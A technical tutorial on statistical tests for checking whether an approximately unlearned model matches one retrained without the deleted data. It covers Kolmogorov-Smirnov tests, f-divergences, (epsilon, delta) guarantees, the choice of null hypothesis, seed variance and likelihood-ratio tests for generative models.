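# Statistical tests for whether an approximately unlearned model matches one retrained without the deleted data

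## Data deletion, retraining and the basics of a statistical test

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model after training. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, most unlearning methods instead adjust the original model, which was trained on all the data, to produce an unlearned model that should behave as a retrained one would. The usual statistical tools for checking whether it does are two-sample tests, which assess whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution, and divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are.

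Many deletion requests come from the people whose data trained the model. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, reproduce an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants. Some participants had withdrawn, so researchers could no longer use their data, but thousands of classifiers had already been trained on the collection. European and Californian privacy law gives users a right to deletion, but it is somewhat unclear whether that right extends to models trained on their data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues) cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both former users' data and the models and algorithms it had derived from that data. Deleting only the database record can also leave a privacy risk, because an attacker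 can sometimes infer from a model's behaviour whether the record was in its training set. Developers may also want to remove the influence of data for reasons other than privacy, such as when the data is mislabelled, outdated, harmful or manipulated (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023, *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*).

Retraining deals with all of these cases, but Sekhari and colleagues estimate that training a modern model takes weeks and resources worth millions, and a developer who retrains on every request has to spend that again each time. The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition accepted only methods that ran in about a fifth of the retraining time or less. The competition's results appear in Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), *Are we making progress in unlearning?*.

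### Exact and approximate deletion

A training run usually starts from random weights and works through the data in small batches in random order, so two runs on the same data with different random seeds end with slightly different weights. Retraining therefore produces a distribution over models, and any single retrained model is one draw from it. The unlearned model is also a draw from a distribution, because it inherits the randomness of the original model and unlearning may add more.

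Under Ginart and colleagues' definition, a deletion procedure is exact if its output has the same distribution as the output of retraining without the deleted data. The two outputs can differ on any particular run.

Exact deletion takes little compute for some models. Ginart and colleagues developed two algorithms for k-means clustering, which groups data points around k centres. One of them rounds every centre to a randomly shifted grid, so that removing one point among many rarely moves a rounded centre. At each deletion request, the algorithm checks whether the point's absence would have changed the outcome and retrains only if so. Over six datasets, the two algorithms made deletion more than a hundred times faster on average. For neural networks, the best-known method is sharding, described in the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The developer splits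 the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. On a deletion request, the developer retrains only the affected sub-model, but this saves nothing when the forget set is scattered over every shard.

Xue and colleagues give a second condition for exactness, that retraining could have produced the unlearned model, and they treat it as equivalent to equality of distribution. It is much weaker, because it ignores how likely retraining is to produce each model. If training ends by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, retraining could in principle produce any weights, so even the untouched original model would meet the condition.

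Approximate deletion requires the unlearned model to be close to the retrained one rather than identical to it, but having similar weights doesn't guarantee that the deleted data leaves no trace. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, show this with a linear regression in which each training example affects only its own weight. If training starts with all weights at zero and leaves out example i, weight i stays at exactly zero. A deletion method that shrinks weight i to a tiny non-zero value produces a model very close to the retrained one, yet anyone who inspects that weight can still tell that example i was used. Their own method for linear classifiers adds random noise to the loss during training. To delete an example, it then removes most of the example's influence with a single correction step, computed from the curvature of the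 loss. With enough noise, the remaining influence can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between training runs, which is the baseline for all the tests that follow.

### Hypotheses, errors and power in a test of eight models

Suppose a clinic has deleted one patient's record from a diagnostic model. An engineer retrains the model without it four times, using different seeds, and runs the deletion procedure on four original models. The engineer then measures the loss of each of the eight resulting models on the deleted record, which is low when the model predicts the record well. Any remaining trace of the record should lower the loss. The losses are 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.1 for the retrained models, and 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.5 for the unlearned models.

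The null hypothesis is that all eight losses come from one distribution, and the alternative is that the unlearned losses come from a different one. To test the null hypothesis, the engineer needs a statistic, a single number that grows as the two samples differ more. One such statistic is the largest gap between the share of unlearned losses and the share of retrained losses at or below the same value. Three of the four unlearned losses and none of the retrained ones are at or below 1.9, so the gap there is 3/4. The gap falls to 1/2 at 2.2 and 1/4 at 2.4, then rises to 1/2 at 2.5 and never reaches 3/4 again, so the statistic is 3/4.

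The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Under the null hypothesis, only chance decides which four of the eight ranked losses belong to the unlearned models, so all 70 ways of choosing them are equally likely. Sixteen of the 70 give a gap of 3/4 or more, so the p-value is 16/70, or about 0.23. The engineer doesn't reject the null hypothesis, because the common convention is to reject it only when the p-value is at most 0.05.

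Such a decision can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the 5% threshold caps its probability. A type II error is failing to reject a false one. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error, and it depends on how false the null hypothesis is and on the number of observations. With four models on each side, the p-value falls below 5% only with complete separation, meaning that the unlearned losses are all lower or all higher than the retrained losses. This occurs in 2 of the 70 possible arrangements, which gives a p-value of 0.029. Suppose the deletion procedure works perfectly in 10% of runs, and in the other 90% leaves a trace strong enough to put the loss below that of any retrained model. The test then has a power of about 72%. If the trace remains in only half of the runs, the power falls to about 15%. With three models on each side, the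 power is zero whatever the procedure does, because even complete separation has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.1.

So the engineer's p-value of 0.23 is no evidence that the deletion worked, because a perfect procedure could easily produce it, and so could one that fails half the time. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value isn't the probability that it is true.

### The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

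The statistic in this example is that of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For a sample of n values, let F(x) be the fraction of them at or below x, a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. Let G(x) be the same for a second sample of m values. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Whelan (2018) notes in *Statistics of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Type* that D depends only on the order of the values, so one could replace the losses with their ranks. The test therefore needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, provided the observations are independent and there are no ties. Whelan also names as a weakness that D measures only the largest gap between the two curves, which is generally not in the tails, where both curves are close to 0 or close to 1. A deletion that fails badly on a few rare cases may therefore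 barely change D.

For large samples there is a formula for the p-value. Rescale the statistic to

λ = D · √(nm/(n+m))

and the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2 · [exp(−2λ²) − exp(−8λ²) + exp(−18λ²) − …]

with the k-th exponent equal to −2k²λ². Once λ exceeds 1 the first term does nearly all the work. Setting 2·exp(−2λ²) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 1.358, so at the 5% level the test rejects when

D > 1.358 · √((n+m)/(nm))

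Suppose there are 100 losses from each side and the largest gap is 0.20. The square root of 100·100/200 is 7.07, so λ is 7.07 · 0.20 = 1.414, λ² is 2, and p is about 2·exp(−4), or 0.037. The critical value is 1.358 · 0.1414 = 0.192, which is below 0.20, so the test rejects. With 50 losses from each side and the same gap, λ is 1, p is 0.27 and the critical value is 0.272. The test no longer rejects, because the samples are smaller.

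The formula holds in the limit of large samples and can be inaccurate for small ones. It can err in either direction. In the four-against-four example, it gives 0.21 where counting gave 0.23, which is too low, and 0.037 for complete separation where the exact figure is 0.029, which is too high. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values…*, notes that the statistician J. L. Hodges found it "highly inaccurate" in the 1950s when comparing a sample of 12 with one of 13 to 18.

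Exact counting was laborious then and is easy now. Picture each ordering of the pooled values as a path on a grid, one step right for a value from the first sample and one step up for a value from the second. The p-value is the share of paths that at some point stray at least D from the diagonal, with both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1. Viehmann computes that share cell by cell. Let C(i, j) be the share of straying paths among those that have used i values from the first sample and j from the second. It equals 1 wherever the cell itself lies at distance D or more, 0 on the two starting edges inside that distance, and otherwise

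C(i, j) = i/(i+j) · C(i−1, j) + j/(i+j) · C(i, j−1)

The last cell, C(n, m), is the p-value. The older routine in SciPy, a widely used Python library, computed one minus the p-value first, so a very small p-value could be lost to rounding error. SciPy adopted Viehmann's scheme in September 2021, which matters when comparing very small p-values from older code.

### Divergences and the (epsilon, delta) guarantee

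A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the size of the sample, while a divergence measures only the difference. For two distributions P and Q with densities p and q, and a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of P from Q is the average of f(p(x)/q(x)) when x comes from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. Choosing f(t) = t·log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) when x comes from P.

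Suppose a retrained model misclassifies a deleted photograph in half of all training runs, and an unlearned model does so in a tenth of them. The KL divergence of the retrained distribution from the unlearned one is 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.9), which is 0.51 in natural logarithms. In the other direction it is 0.37. Because KL is not symmetric, a reported value means little unless the reader knows which distribution came first.

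KL is an average, so a rare but very revealing outcome can hide in it. The guarantee that most of the theory uses is closer to a worst case. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained model, both random. A deletion procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R in S] + δ

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U in S] + δ

The inequalities mean that an event's probability under one distribution is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, an event that has probability 0.10 after retraining must have a probability between 0.033 and 0.282 after unlearning, which is a fairly loose tolerance. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical and the deletion is exact. The guarantee is also a bound on f-divergences. The first inequality is hardest to satisfy when S is the set of models whose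 density under U exceeds e^ε times their density under R. The smallest δ that works for that set is the f-divergence with f(t) = max(t − e^ε, 0), called the hockey-stick divergence after the shape of the graph of f.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a guarantee for training algorithms. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on the other. Guo and colleagues point out that such an algorithm needs no deletion step for a single record, since the original model is already nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. However, most private models lose significant accuracy as a result. Unlearning is a weaker requirement because only the forget set has to lose its influence, and the developer can remove that influence after the deletion request arrives.

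The literature contains similar definitions that differ in ways that matter to a tester. The approximate version in Ginart and colleagues has only one inequality, and their δ is a multiplier, so values near 1 are strict. Guo and colleagues made the condition two-sided and gave δ its present role as an additive allowance. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions. They also distinguished the model a developer publishes from the internal state the developer keeps. Their weaker version requires only the published model to look retrained, and a test on published models provides no evidence about the internal state.

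Sekhari and colleagues instead compare the unlearned model with the result of training on the retain set and then running the deletion procedure on an empty request. If that procedure finishes by adding noise, both sides receive the noise. Testing such a method against plainly retrained models therefore tests a claim that its designers never made. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set, whereas the earlier definitions cover all of them. Their definition is weaker, but it is the only one of these that an experiment can come close to testing, since no one can retrain for every possible request.

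Even then, the inequalities cover every set of possible models, and a neural network may have millions of weights, while a KS test needs one number per observation. The test can still be applied to a number computed from each model, such as its loss on a deleted record, because applying the same function to both models never makes the two distributions easier to tell apart. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states this property for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, and f-divergences share it. If the losses on a deleted record differ in distribution, the models do too. The reverse doesn't hold, because two quite different distributions of models can produce the same distribution of losses on that record. Published tests therefore differ a good deal in which number they compute and which hypothesis they take as the null, and some estimate ε itself from batches of trained models.

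## Deciding what to compare and which hypothesis to test

Before computing a statistic, anyone testing a deletion has to decide what counts as one observation and which null hypothesis to test. These choices determine whether the p-value applies to one particular model or to the deletion method in general, and whether a rejection is evidence that the unlearned model matches a retrained one or that it differs.

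What to observe depends partly on who needs the result. In the verification setting that Xue and colleagues describe, a data owner requests deletion, a provider returns a model said to have forgotten the data, and an auditor checks that model. The auditor needs to know about the one model delivered, while a developer choosing a deletion method needs to know what the method will do over many runs. The (ε, δ) guarantee also concerns many runs, because it compares distributions over models.

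### Three designs

A generative model produces new images or text resembling its training data, so one observation can be one generated sample. Kong and Alfeld (2022), in *Approximate Data Deletion in Generative Models*, use generated samples in a likelihood-ratio test, assuming that a user can only draw samples from the model. For generators of handwritten digits, they drew batches of 1,000 images, computed one statistic per batch and repeated this 100 times. The repetition shows how much the statistic varies between batches from the same model, but not between training runs. Some models don't vary between training runs, such as kernel density estimation, which Kong and Alfeld also tested. It places a small Gaussian bump on each training point and adds up the bumps. This involves no random seed, so retraining always gives the same model.

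In the item design, one observation is one model's score on one item in the forget set, such as its loss on a record. TOFU, a benchmark for removing facts about fictitious authors from language models, applies a KS test to these scores. The forget set limits the sample size, so deleting a person's 20 records gives only 20 observations per model. The two samples also aren't independent, because both models are usually scored on the same items. An item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so the samples are more alike than independent samples would be, and the test rejects less often.

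The item design also doesn't track which score belongs to which item. Swapping one model's scores on two records leaves its pooled distribution unchanged. Simple averages have the same problem. Many papers report only the accuracy gap, the difference between the two models' average accuracy on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar gaps performed very differently on the team's own measure, which compares the models one example at a time.

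That measure uses the model design, in which one observation is one trained model's output on a fixed example. Triantafillou and colleagues take the model's confidence in the correct label of a single deleted image, rescale it to make its distribution closer to Gaussian, and collect this number from many retrained and many unlearned models. The test of eight diagnostic models in the previous section used the same design on a very small scale. In this design, the observations are draws from the distributions in the definition of unlearning, but each one requires a training run. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, generated 5,000 models from each distribution and split them into ten groups of 500 to run each test ten times. This was feasible because their image classifier was very small.

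| Design | One observation | What varies | What the sample size counts | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated-sample | A sample generated by one model | The randomness of generation | Generated samples, or batches of them | That pair of models |
| Item | One model's score on one forget-set item | The items | Items in the forget set | That pair of models, on those items |
| Model | One trained model's output on a fixed example | The seeds of training and deletion | Trained models | The deletion method, for that dataset, forget set and example |

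### Four null hypotheses

Suppose original models misclassify a deleted photograph in 10% of training runs, retrained models in 50% and unlearned models in 40%. The deletion method has removed most of the photograph's influence, but not all of it. If an engineer has 1,000 models of each kind and observes exactly these percentages, four tests at the 5% level would give the following results.

| Null hypothesis | Result | What a rejection means |
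|---|---|---|
| The data were not deleted | Rejected: 40% is far from 10% | Good news: the model differs from the original |
| Unlearned equals retrained | Rejected: 40% against 50% gives p below 0.0001 | Bad news: the model differs from a retrained one |
| Unlearned and retrained agree within ε | Rejected for ε = 0.1, not rejected for ε = 0.5 | Bad news: the difference exceeds the tolerance |
| Unlearned is at least as close to retrained as to original | Not rejected: the distances are 10 and 30 points | Bad news: the model is closer to the original |

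Kong and Alfeld's null hypothesis is that the data were not deleted. A type I error would mean declaring the data deleted when they are still in use, so the 5% threshold protects the data owner, and a sample that is too small usually leaves the deletion unproven. But they treat rejecting the original model as evidence for the retrained one, which assumes that the model must be one or the other, and an approximately unlearned model is usually neither. In the example, the test rejects "not deleted" although the method has closed only 30 of the 40 points between the original and retrained models.

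Taking "unlearned equals retrained" as the null hypothesis reverses the burden of proof, because the method passes unless the test finds a difference. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who receives one model and tests whether it came from retraining or unlearning. If the adversary can reject retraining, the model has kept some information about the deleted data. The 5% threshold now limits the probability of rejecting a method that works, but nothing limits the probability of missing a real trace of the deleted data. With the same percentages but only 40 models of each kind, the p-value would be 0.37, so the same imperfect method would pass because the engineer had trained fewer models.

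With enough models, though, almost any approximate method fails a test of exact equality. Ribero and colleagues cite *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) for the result that gradient-based unlearning can't match retraining if it ignores the path the original training took.

A tolerance ε makes the hypothesis less strict. Ribero and colleagues express this relaxed hypothesis as a hockey-stick divergence of zero in both directions, with δ set to zero. In the photograph example, the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The hypothesis holds only if ε is at least log 1.25, or about 0.22, so it is true for ε = 0.5 but false for ε = 0.1.

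An unlearning method can satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee even when a test rejects exact equality. Pandey and colleagues describe such guarantees with a trade-off function, which gives the smallest type II error any test can achieve at each type I error. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, a test with a 5% type I error has a type II error of at least 0.99 − 2.718 · 0.05 = 0.854, so its power is at most about 15%. That limit applies to an adversary who sees a single model, and an engineer with 1,000 models can detect much smaller differences.

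Testing the relative hypothesis, as Ribero and colleagues do with a three-sample test, requires original models as well as retrained and unlearned ones. An unlearning method can pass despite small departures from retraining, but it could also pass while leaving almost half of the photograph's influence in place.

Papers differ in which hypothesis they call the null, so a reader has to check before interpreting a p-value. Pandey and colleagues call "retrained" the null and "unlearned" the alternative. Triantafillou and colleagues do the reverse, which doesn't affect their estimate of ε because it treats the two types of error symmetrically.

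### Testing retrained models against each other

An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one even if it retains no trace of the deleted data, because two models retrained without that data also differ from each other. The engineer therefore also needs to run the test on pairs of retrained models, with the same sample sizes, as a control.

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 within any one model, and that the models' mean scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. An engineer draws n independent scores from each of two equally valid retrained models and compares the averages with an ordinary 5% test. The difference between the averages has two sources:

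- Sampling noise within the models contributes a variance of 2/n.
- The difference between the models' true means contributes 2 · 0.05², or 0.005, whatever n is.

The test accounts only for sampling noise. With 400 scores from each model, that noise also has a variance of 0.005, so the true variance is twice what the test assumes. The standardised difference then has a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1, and its absolute value exceeds the usual cut-off of 1.96 about 17% of the time. With 10,000 scores from each model, the true variance is 26 times the assumed one, and the test rejects about 70% of the time.

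| Scores from each model | Rejection rate for two valid retrained models |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 400 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 90% |

The KS test is less sensitive to a small shift in the mean, so its rejection rate would rise more slowly, but it would also approach 100%. These rejections correctly show that the two models' score distributions differ, but they are misleading as evidence about deletion because each model is only one observation of its training procedure, however many scores are sampled from it. In this example, even unlimited scores from one model would estimate the procedure's mean no more precisely than about 400 scores, each from a different model.

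The control can also set the threshold. The engineer keeps one retrained model as a reference, trains 19 more with different seeds, and computes the KS statistic of each of the 19, and of the unlearned model, against the reference. If unlearning produced the same distribution of models as retraining, each of the 20 statistics would be equally likely to be the largest. Rejecting the unlearned model when its statistic is the largest therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1/20, or 0.05. Drawing more samples from each model makes its statistic more precise without raising this rate.

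In the model design, the test should reject a control trained with the same recipe about 5% of the time, the nominal rate, because both groups come from one distribution. A higher rate points to an error in the procedure. A harder check is to change the recipe. Ribero and colleagues retrained models without the ten deleted images but either doubled the batch size or halved the number of passes through the data. At ε = 0, three of their four tests rejected both kinds of retrained model every time. At ε = 0.1, their hockey-stick test still rejected the models with the larger batch size in 40% of repetitions and the models with shorter training in every repetition. It rejected models unlearned by pruning, which removes the neurons most active on the deleted images, in only 10% of repetitions. A test that rejects valid retraining more often than a crude deletion method is responding to something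 other than the deleted data.

### Which seeds have to vary

The unlearned side has its own version of the problem, because its randomness comes from both the original training and the deletion. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the two. If an engineer trains I original models and runs the deletion method J times on each, the variance of the average result is

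(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)

where σ²_train is the variance due to training seeds and σ²_unlearn the variance due to unlearning seeds. Raising J shrinks only the second term. With one original model, the variance never falls below σ²_train, just as extra scores from one model couldn't remove the variation between models above.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated both terms for image classifiers, using 75 training seeds with ten unlearning seeds each. One method they tested, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Its deterministic version gives the same result every time it is run on the same original model. But when the method deleted a whole class of images, accuracy on that class varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. Testing on a single original model could therefore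 make the method look much better or worse than it usually is.

Training seeds don't always cause most of the variance. When a method that retrains the model on random labels for the forget set deleted a whole class, accuracy on that class was almost the same whatever the seeds. When it deleted only part of a broader class, most of the variance came from the unlearning seeds. The variance can also grow with the number of unlearning steps, as it did when Yu and colleagues repeated unlearning on a small language model with four seeds.

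A reported number of seeds therefore means little unless we know what each seed changed. In the 2023 competition, the organisers ran every entry 512 times from a single original model, so the unlearned models shared one training seed. *Unmerge* (2026) reports results for three seeds, which change only the initial weights and not the order of the data. In its experiments that start from a pretrained checkpoint, the initial weights are fixed too, so retraining is deterministic. All three seeds then share one retrained model, and a retrained-against-retrained control would compare that model with itself.

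In some benchmarks, training is fast enough to repeat with different seeds. Lanyon and colleagues trained a new original model for TOFU in about ten minutes, starting from a pretrained language model with a billion parameters. Training one of their image classifiers took about as long.

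## Testing a generative model with likelihood ratios and f-divergences

The generated-sample design needs little training, because a generative model can supply as many samples as the tester wants. Kong and Alfeld's test avoids retraining by estimating from the training data how a retrained model would differ from the original. In the revised version, published at ECAI 2023, Theorems 7 to 9 of the 2022 version are Theorems 18 to 20.

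The test assumes that the model is either the original or the retrained one, so its null hypothesis, "not deleted", has only one alternative. Kong and Alfeld distinguish this from a two-sample test, whose alternative is any model other than the original. A single alternative allows a stronger test. When both densities are known, the likelihood-ratio test has the lowest type II error of any test with the same type I error, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The main task is therefore to estimate the density ratio.

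### Estimating the density ratio without retraining

Write p(x) for the original model's density at a sample x, and p′(x) for the retrained model's. The density ratio is

r(x) = p′(x) / p(x)

The ratio of the retrained model's density to the original model's is below 1 where deletion makes a sample less likely, usually near the deleted points. Elsewhere it tends to be a little above 1, because both densities must integrate to 1.

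Kong and Alfeld's simplest estimator uses a classifier that gives the probability h(x) that a training point at x belongs to the forget set. If the full training set has N points and the forget set has N′, the estimate is

r̂(x) = N/(N − N′) · (1 − h(x)) / (1 + h(x))

The formula treats the full training set and the retain set as two separate samples, so the classifier has to count each retained point twice, once for each set, and each deleted point once. Suppose a developer deletes 40 of 400 points, and the forget set makes up half of the points in one region. With double counting, h is 1/3 there and the estimate is 1.11 · (2/3)/(4/3), or 0.56. This is correct for a model whose density follows the local share of training points, since deletion halves the number of points in the region and shrinks the whole set from 400 to 360. If the classifier counted every point once, h would be 1/2 and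 the estimate would be 0.37.

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the double counting with a simpler formula. It uses an ordinary classifier's probability that x belongs to the retain set, which equals the density ratio up to a constant factor. In the example, 1.11 · 0.5 again gives 0.56.

For images, Kong and Alfeld train a neural network instead. The network assigns a number T(x) to each image, and training maximises

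(average of T(x) over the retain set) − (average of exp(T(x) − 1) over the full training set)

With unlimited data, the maximum of this expression is the KL divergence between the two data distributions, and the network reaches it when T(x) = 1 + log r(x). The ratio estimate is therefore r̂(x) = exp(T(x) − 1). Anyone implementing the method should check the constant, because the published objective has exp(T(x)) in its second term but the published ratio formula has exp(T(x) − 1). Using both as printed makes every ratio too small by a factor of e. This shifts every log ratio by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons of average log ratios between two models, but it does distort the ASC statistic described below.

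Both methods need the full training set, with the forget set marked. Someone who has asked for deletion may be able to sample from the model but usually can't fit the ratio, so the test is mainly useful to the developer or to an auditor with access to the data.

A more serious limitation is that the neural estimate approaches the ratio between the distributions behind the two training sets, not the ratio between the two models. Kong and Alfeld mention this as a possible source of bias. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the two distributions are the same and their ratio is 1 everywhere. A perfect estimate would give a test with no power, even if the original generator had memorised the deleted images. The method is better suited to deletions that change the composition of the data, which are the kind Kong and Alfeld tested.

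### Deletion by rejection sampling

The developer can also use the estimated ratio to delete data, by filtering the original model's output and leaving the model unchanged. For each sample x, the developer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps the sample if r̂(x) > B·u, where B is at least the largest value of r̂. A sample therefore survives with probability r̂(x)/B, and the surviving samples have a density proportional to r̂(x)·p(x). If the estimated ratio is correct, this is the retrained model's density.

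About one sample in B is kept. Kong and Alfeld set B to 10 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so the generator has to make about ten images for each one it releases. Fitting the ratio was still 10.9 times faster than retraining on MNIST and 12.0 times faster on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. But the original weights don't change, so anyone who obtains them has the original model.

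### The LR and ASC statistics

The likelihood-ratio (LR) statistic for a batch of m samples y from the tested model is the average log density ratio:

LR = (1/m) · Σ log r(y)

The mean of LR is the KL divergence of the tested model from the original minus its KL divergence from the retrained model. LR is therefore negative on average for the original model and positive on average for the retrained model, as well as for any other model that is closer in KL divergence to the retrained model than to the original.

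Suppose the original model generates numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the retrained model from a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and the same standard deviation. Then log r(x) = 0.1x − 0.005, and the mean of LR is −0.005 for the original model and 0.005 for the retrained one. For a third model with mean 3, the mean of LR is 0.295. A test that rejects the null hypothesis for large LR would give stronger evidence of deletion for this third model than for the retrained one, even though the third model resembles neither of the others. The tester should therefore also check that LR isn't too large, which requires an estimate of its distribution under retraining.

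The ASC statistic, named after Ali, Silvey and Csiszár, uses a second batch of m samples from the original model. For the f-divergence defined by a function f,

ASC = (1/m) · [Σ over the original batch + Σ over the tested batch] of f(r(y)) / (1 + r(y))

If the tested batch comes from the retrained model, the mean of ASC is exactly the f-divergence of the retrained model from the original. The factor 1 + r in the denominator cancels because adding the two densities gives p(x)·(1 + r(x)). If the tested batch comes from the original, the mean is the average of 2f(r)/(1 + r), which generally isn't zero, so the statistic estimates the divergence only when the alternative hypothesis is true. In an appendix, Kong and Alfeld describe the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel statistic that needs no density ratio.

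Kong and Alfeld compare distributions of these statistics and don't give a p-value for a single model, but a tester can easily compute one. The tester draws 99 batches from the original model, computes LR for each, and counts how many are at least as large as the tested batch's LR. Adding 1 to the count and dividing by 100 gives the p-value. As long as the tester fits r̂ before drawing the batches, a poor estimate reduces the test's power but leaves the type I error at its nominal level, because the same function scores every batch.

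### What the three theorems guarantee

Kong and Alfeld's theorems limit how far a statistic computed with the estimated ratio can be from the same statistic computed with the true one. Theorem 18, on LR, assumes that the learning algorithm is ratio-consistent. This means that, with high probability, the density it learns from N points is within a factor c_N of the true density everywhere, and that c_N approaches 1 as N grows. The theorem then says that, with high probability, some estimator exists for which the two LR values differ by at most

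2 · (log c_N + log c_(N−N′))

If both factors are 1.01, the bound is 0.04. In the Gaussian example, the mean likelihood ratio differs by only 0.01 between the two hypotheses, so a model accurate to 1% everywhere could have an error four times that difference.

Ratio consistency is also a very demanding assumption because it must hold everywhere. Kernel density estimation with narrow Gaussian kernels doesn't satisfy it even on Gaussian data, because far from the training points the learned density falls faster than the true one, so the ratio of true to learned density grows without limit. The estimator in the proof also differs from those described above. It comes from training a ratio-consistent algorithm on the full training set and again on the retain set, which is itself a form of retraining.

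Theorem 19 assumes that the estimated ratio is accurate and makes no assumption about the learning algorithm. If log r̂ is within ε of log r everywhere, the two LR values differ by at most ε. If the average error is at most ε under both the original and the retrained model, they differ by at most ε/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 20 gives a similar bound of 2ε/δ for ASC, where ε is the average error in f(r)/(1 + r).

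The average version is useful only if the estimated ratio is very accurate. In the Gaussian example, keeping the error in LR below a tenth of the effect (0.001) with 95% probability would require an ε of 0.00005. The size of log r there is typically 0.08, so the estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.06%. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel in an average and the proof doesn't use this. None of the three theorems gives the power of the test.

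### How many samples the LR statistic needs

Kong and Alfeld give the means and variances of LR under both hypotheses. They don't derive sample sizes from these values, but the algebra is short.

Let J be the gap between the two means, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and let v be the variance of log r for a single sample. The standard deviation of LR is √(v/m), so the number of standard deviations between the two means is

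s = J · √(m/v)

For large batches, both distributions of LR are close to Gaussian. If their standard deviations are equal, the KS statistic from a very large number of batches is

D = 2Φ(s/2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard Gaussian.

When the models differ only slightly, the formulas simplify. Write r = 1 + u, where u is small and averages zero under the original model, and let χ be the average of u². Each KL divergence is then about χ/2, so J and v are both about χ and

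s ≈ √(mχ)

A separation of s standard deviations therefore requires about s²/χ samples per batch. In the Gaussian example, χ is about 0.01, so a separation of 2 standard deviations requires about 400 samples.

| Batch size m | Separation s | KS statistic D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| 2,500 | 5.0 | 0.99 |

The two models are the same in every row, so D changes only because the batch size m does. Values from two papers are therefore comparable only if their batch sizes match. With the exact ratio, D is the total variation distance between whole batches, which is the most that the two models' probabilities can differ for any event involving m samples. It is the distance between the models themselves only in the first row, where the batch size is 1.

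These calculations assume that the tester knows r. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) covers the case where the tester can only draw samples from the two candidate models. If the models' total variation distance is ε and the tester first learns both densities to within about ε/10, the test needs on the order of 1/ε² tested samples, which is also the best possible rate when the densities are known. In the Gaussian example, that is about 600 samples. A tester who collects many more tested samples needs far fewer samples from the candidates than learning their densities would take. *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2023) demonstrates the same trade-off on real data, and *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies the case where many samples are available from one candidate and only a few from the other.

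### Why the choice of f matters for ASC

The same expansion shows how ASC compares with LR. This calculation isn't in Kong and Alfeld either. Take f(t) = t·log t, which gives the KL divergence. For small u, f(r)/(1 + r) is about u/2, so the gap between the two means is χ/2, half of what it is for LR. Each of the two batches contributes a variance of χ/(4m), which makes χ/(2m) in total. The separation is therefore

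s ≈ √(mχ/2)

and ASC needs about twice LR's batch size to reach the same separation. The batch from the original model adds noise but carries no information about the tested model. In the Gaussian example with m = 400, the separation falls from 2 standard deviations to 1.4, and D from 0.68 to 0.52.

ASC can do much worse than this. Adding c·(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, leaves the divergence unchanged, because r − 1 averages zero under the original model. But it does change the statistic, since f(r)/(1 + r) becomes approximately

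(1 + c)·u/2 − c·u²/4

For most values of c, the first term dominates and the separation stays about the same. At c = −1 that term disappears, leaving u²/4, which has nearly the same average under both models. In the Gaussian example with m = 400, the separation drops to about 0.05 standard deviations. Reaching 2 standard deviations would take about 640,000 samples, compared with 800 for t·log t, even though both functions define the same KL divergence.

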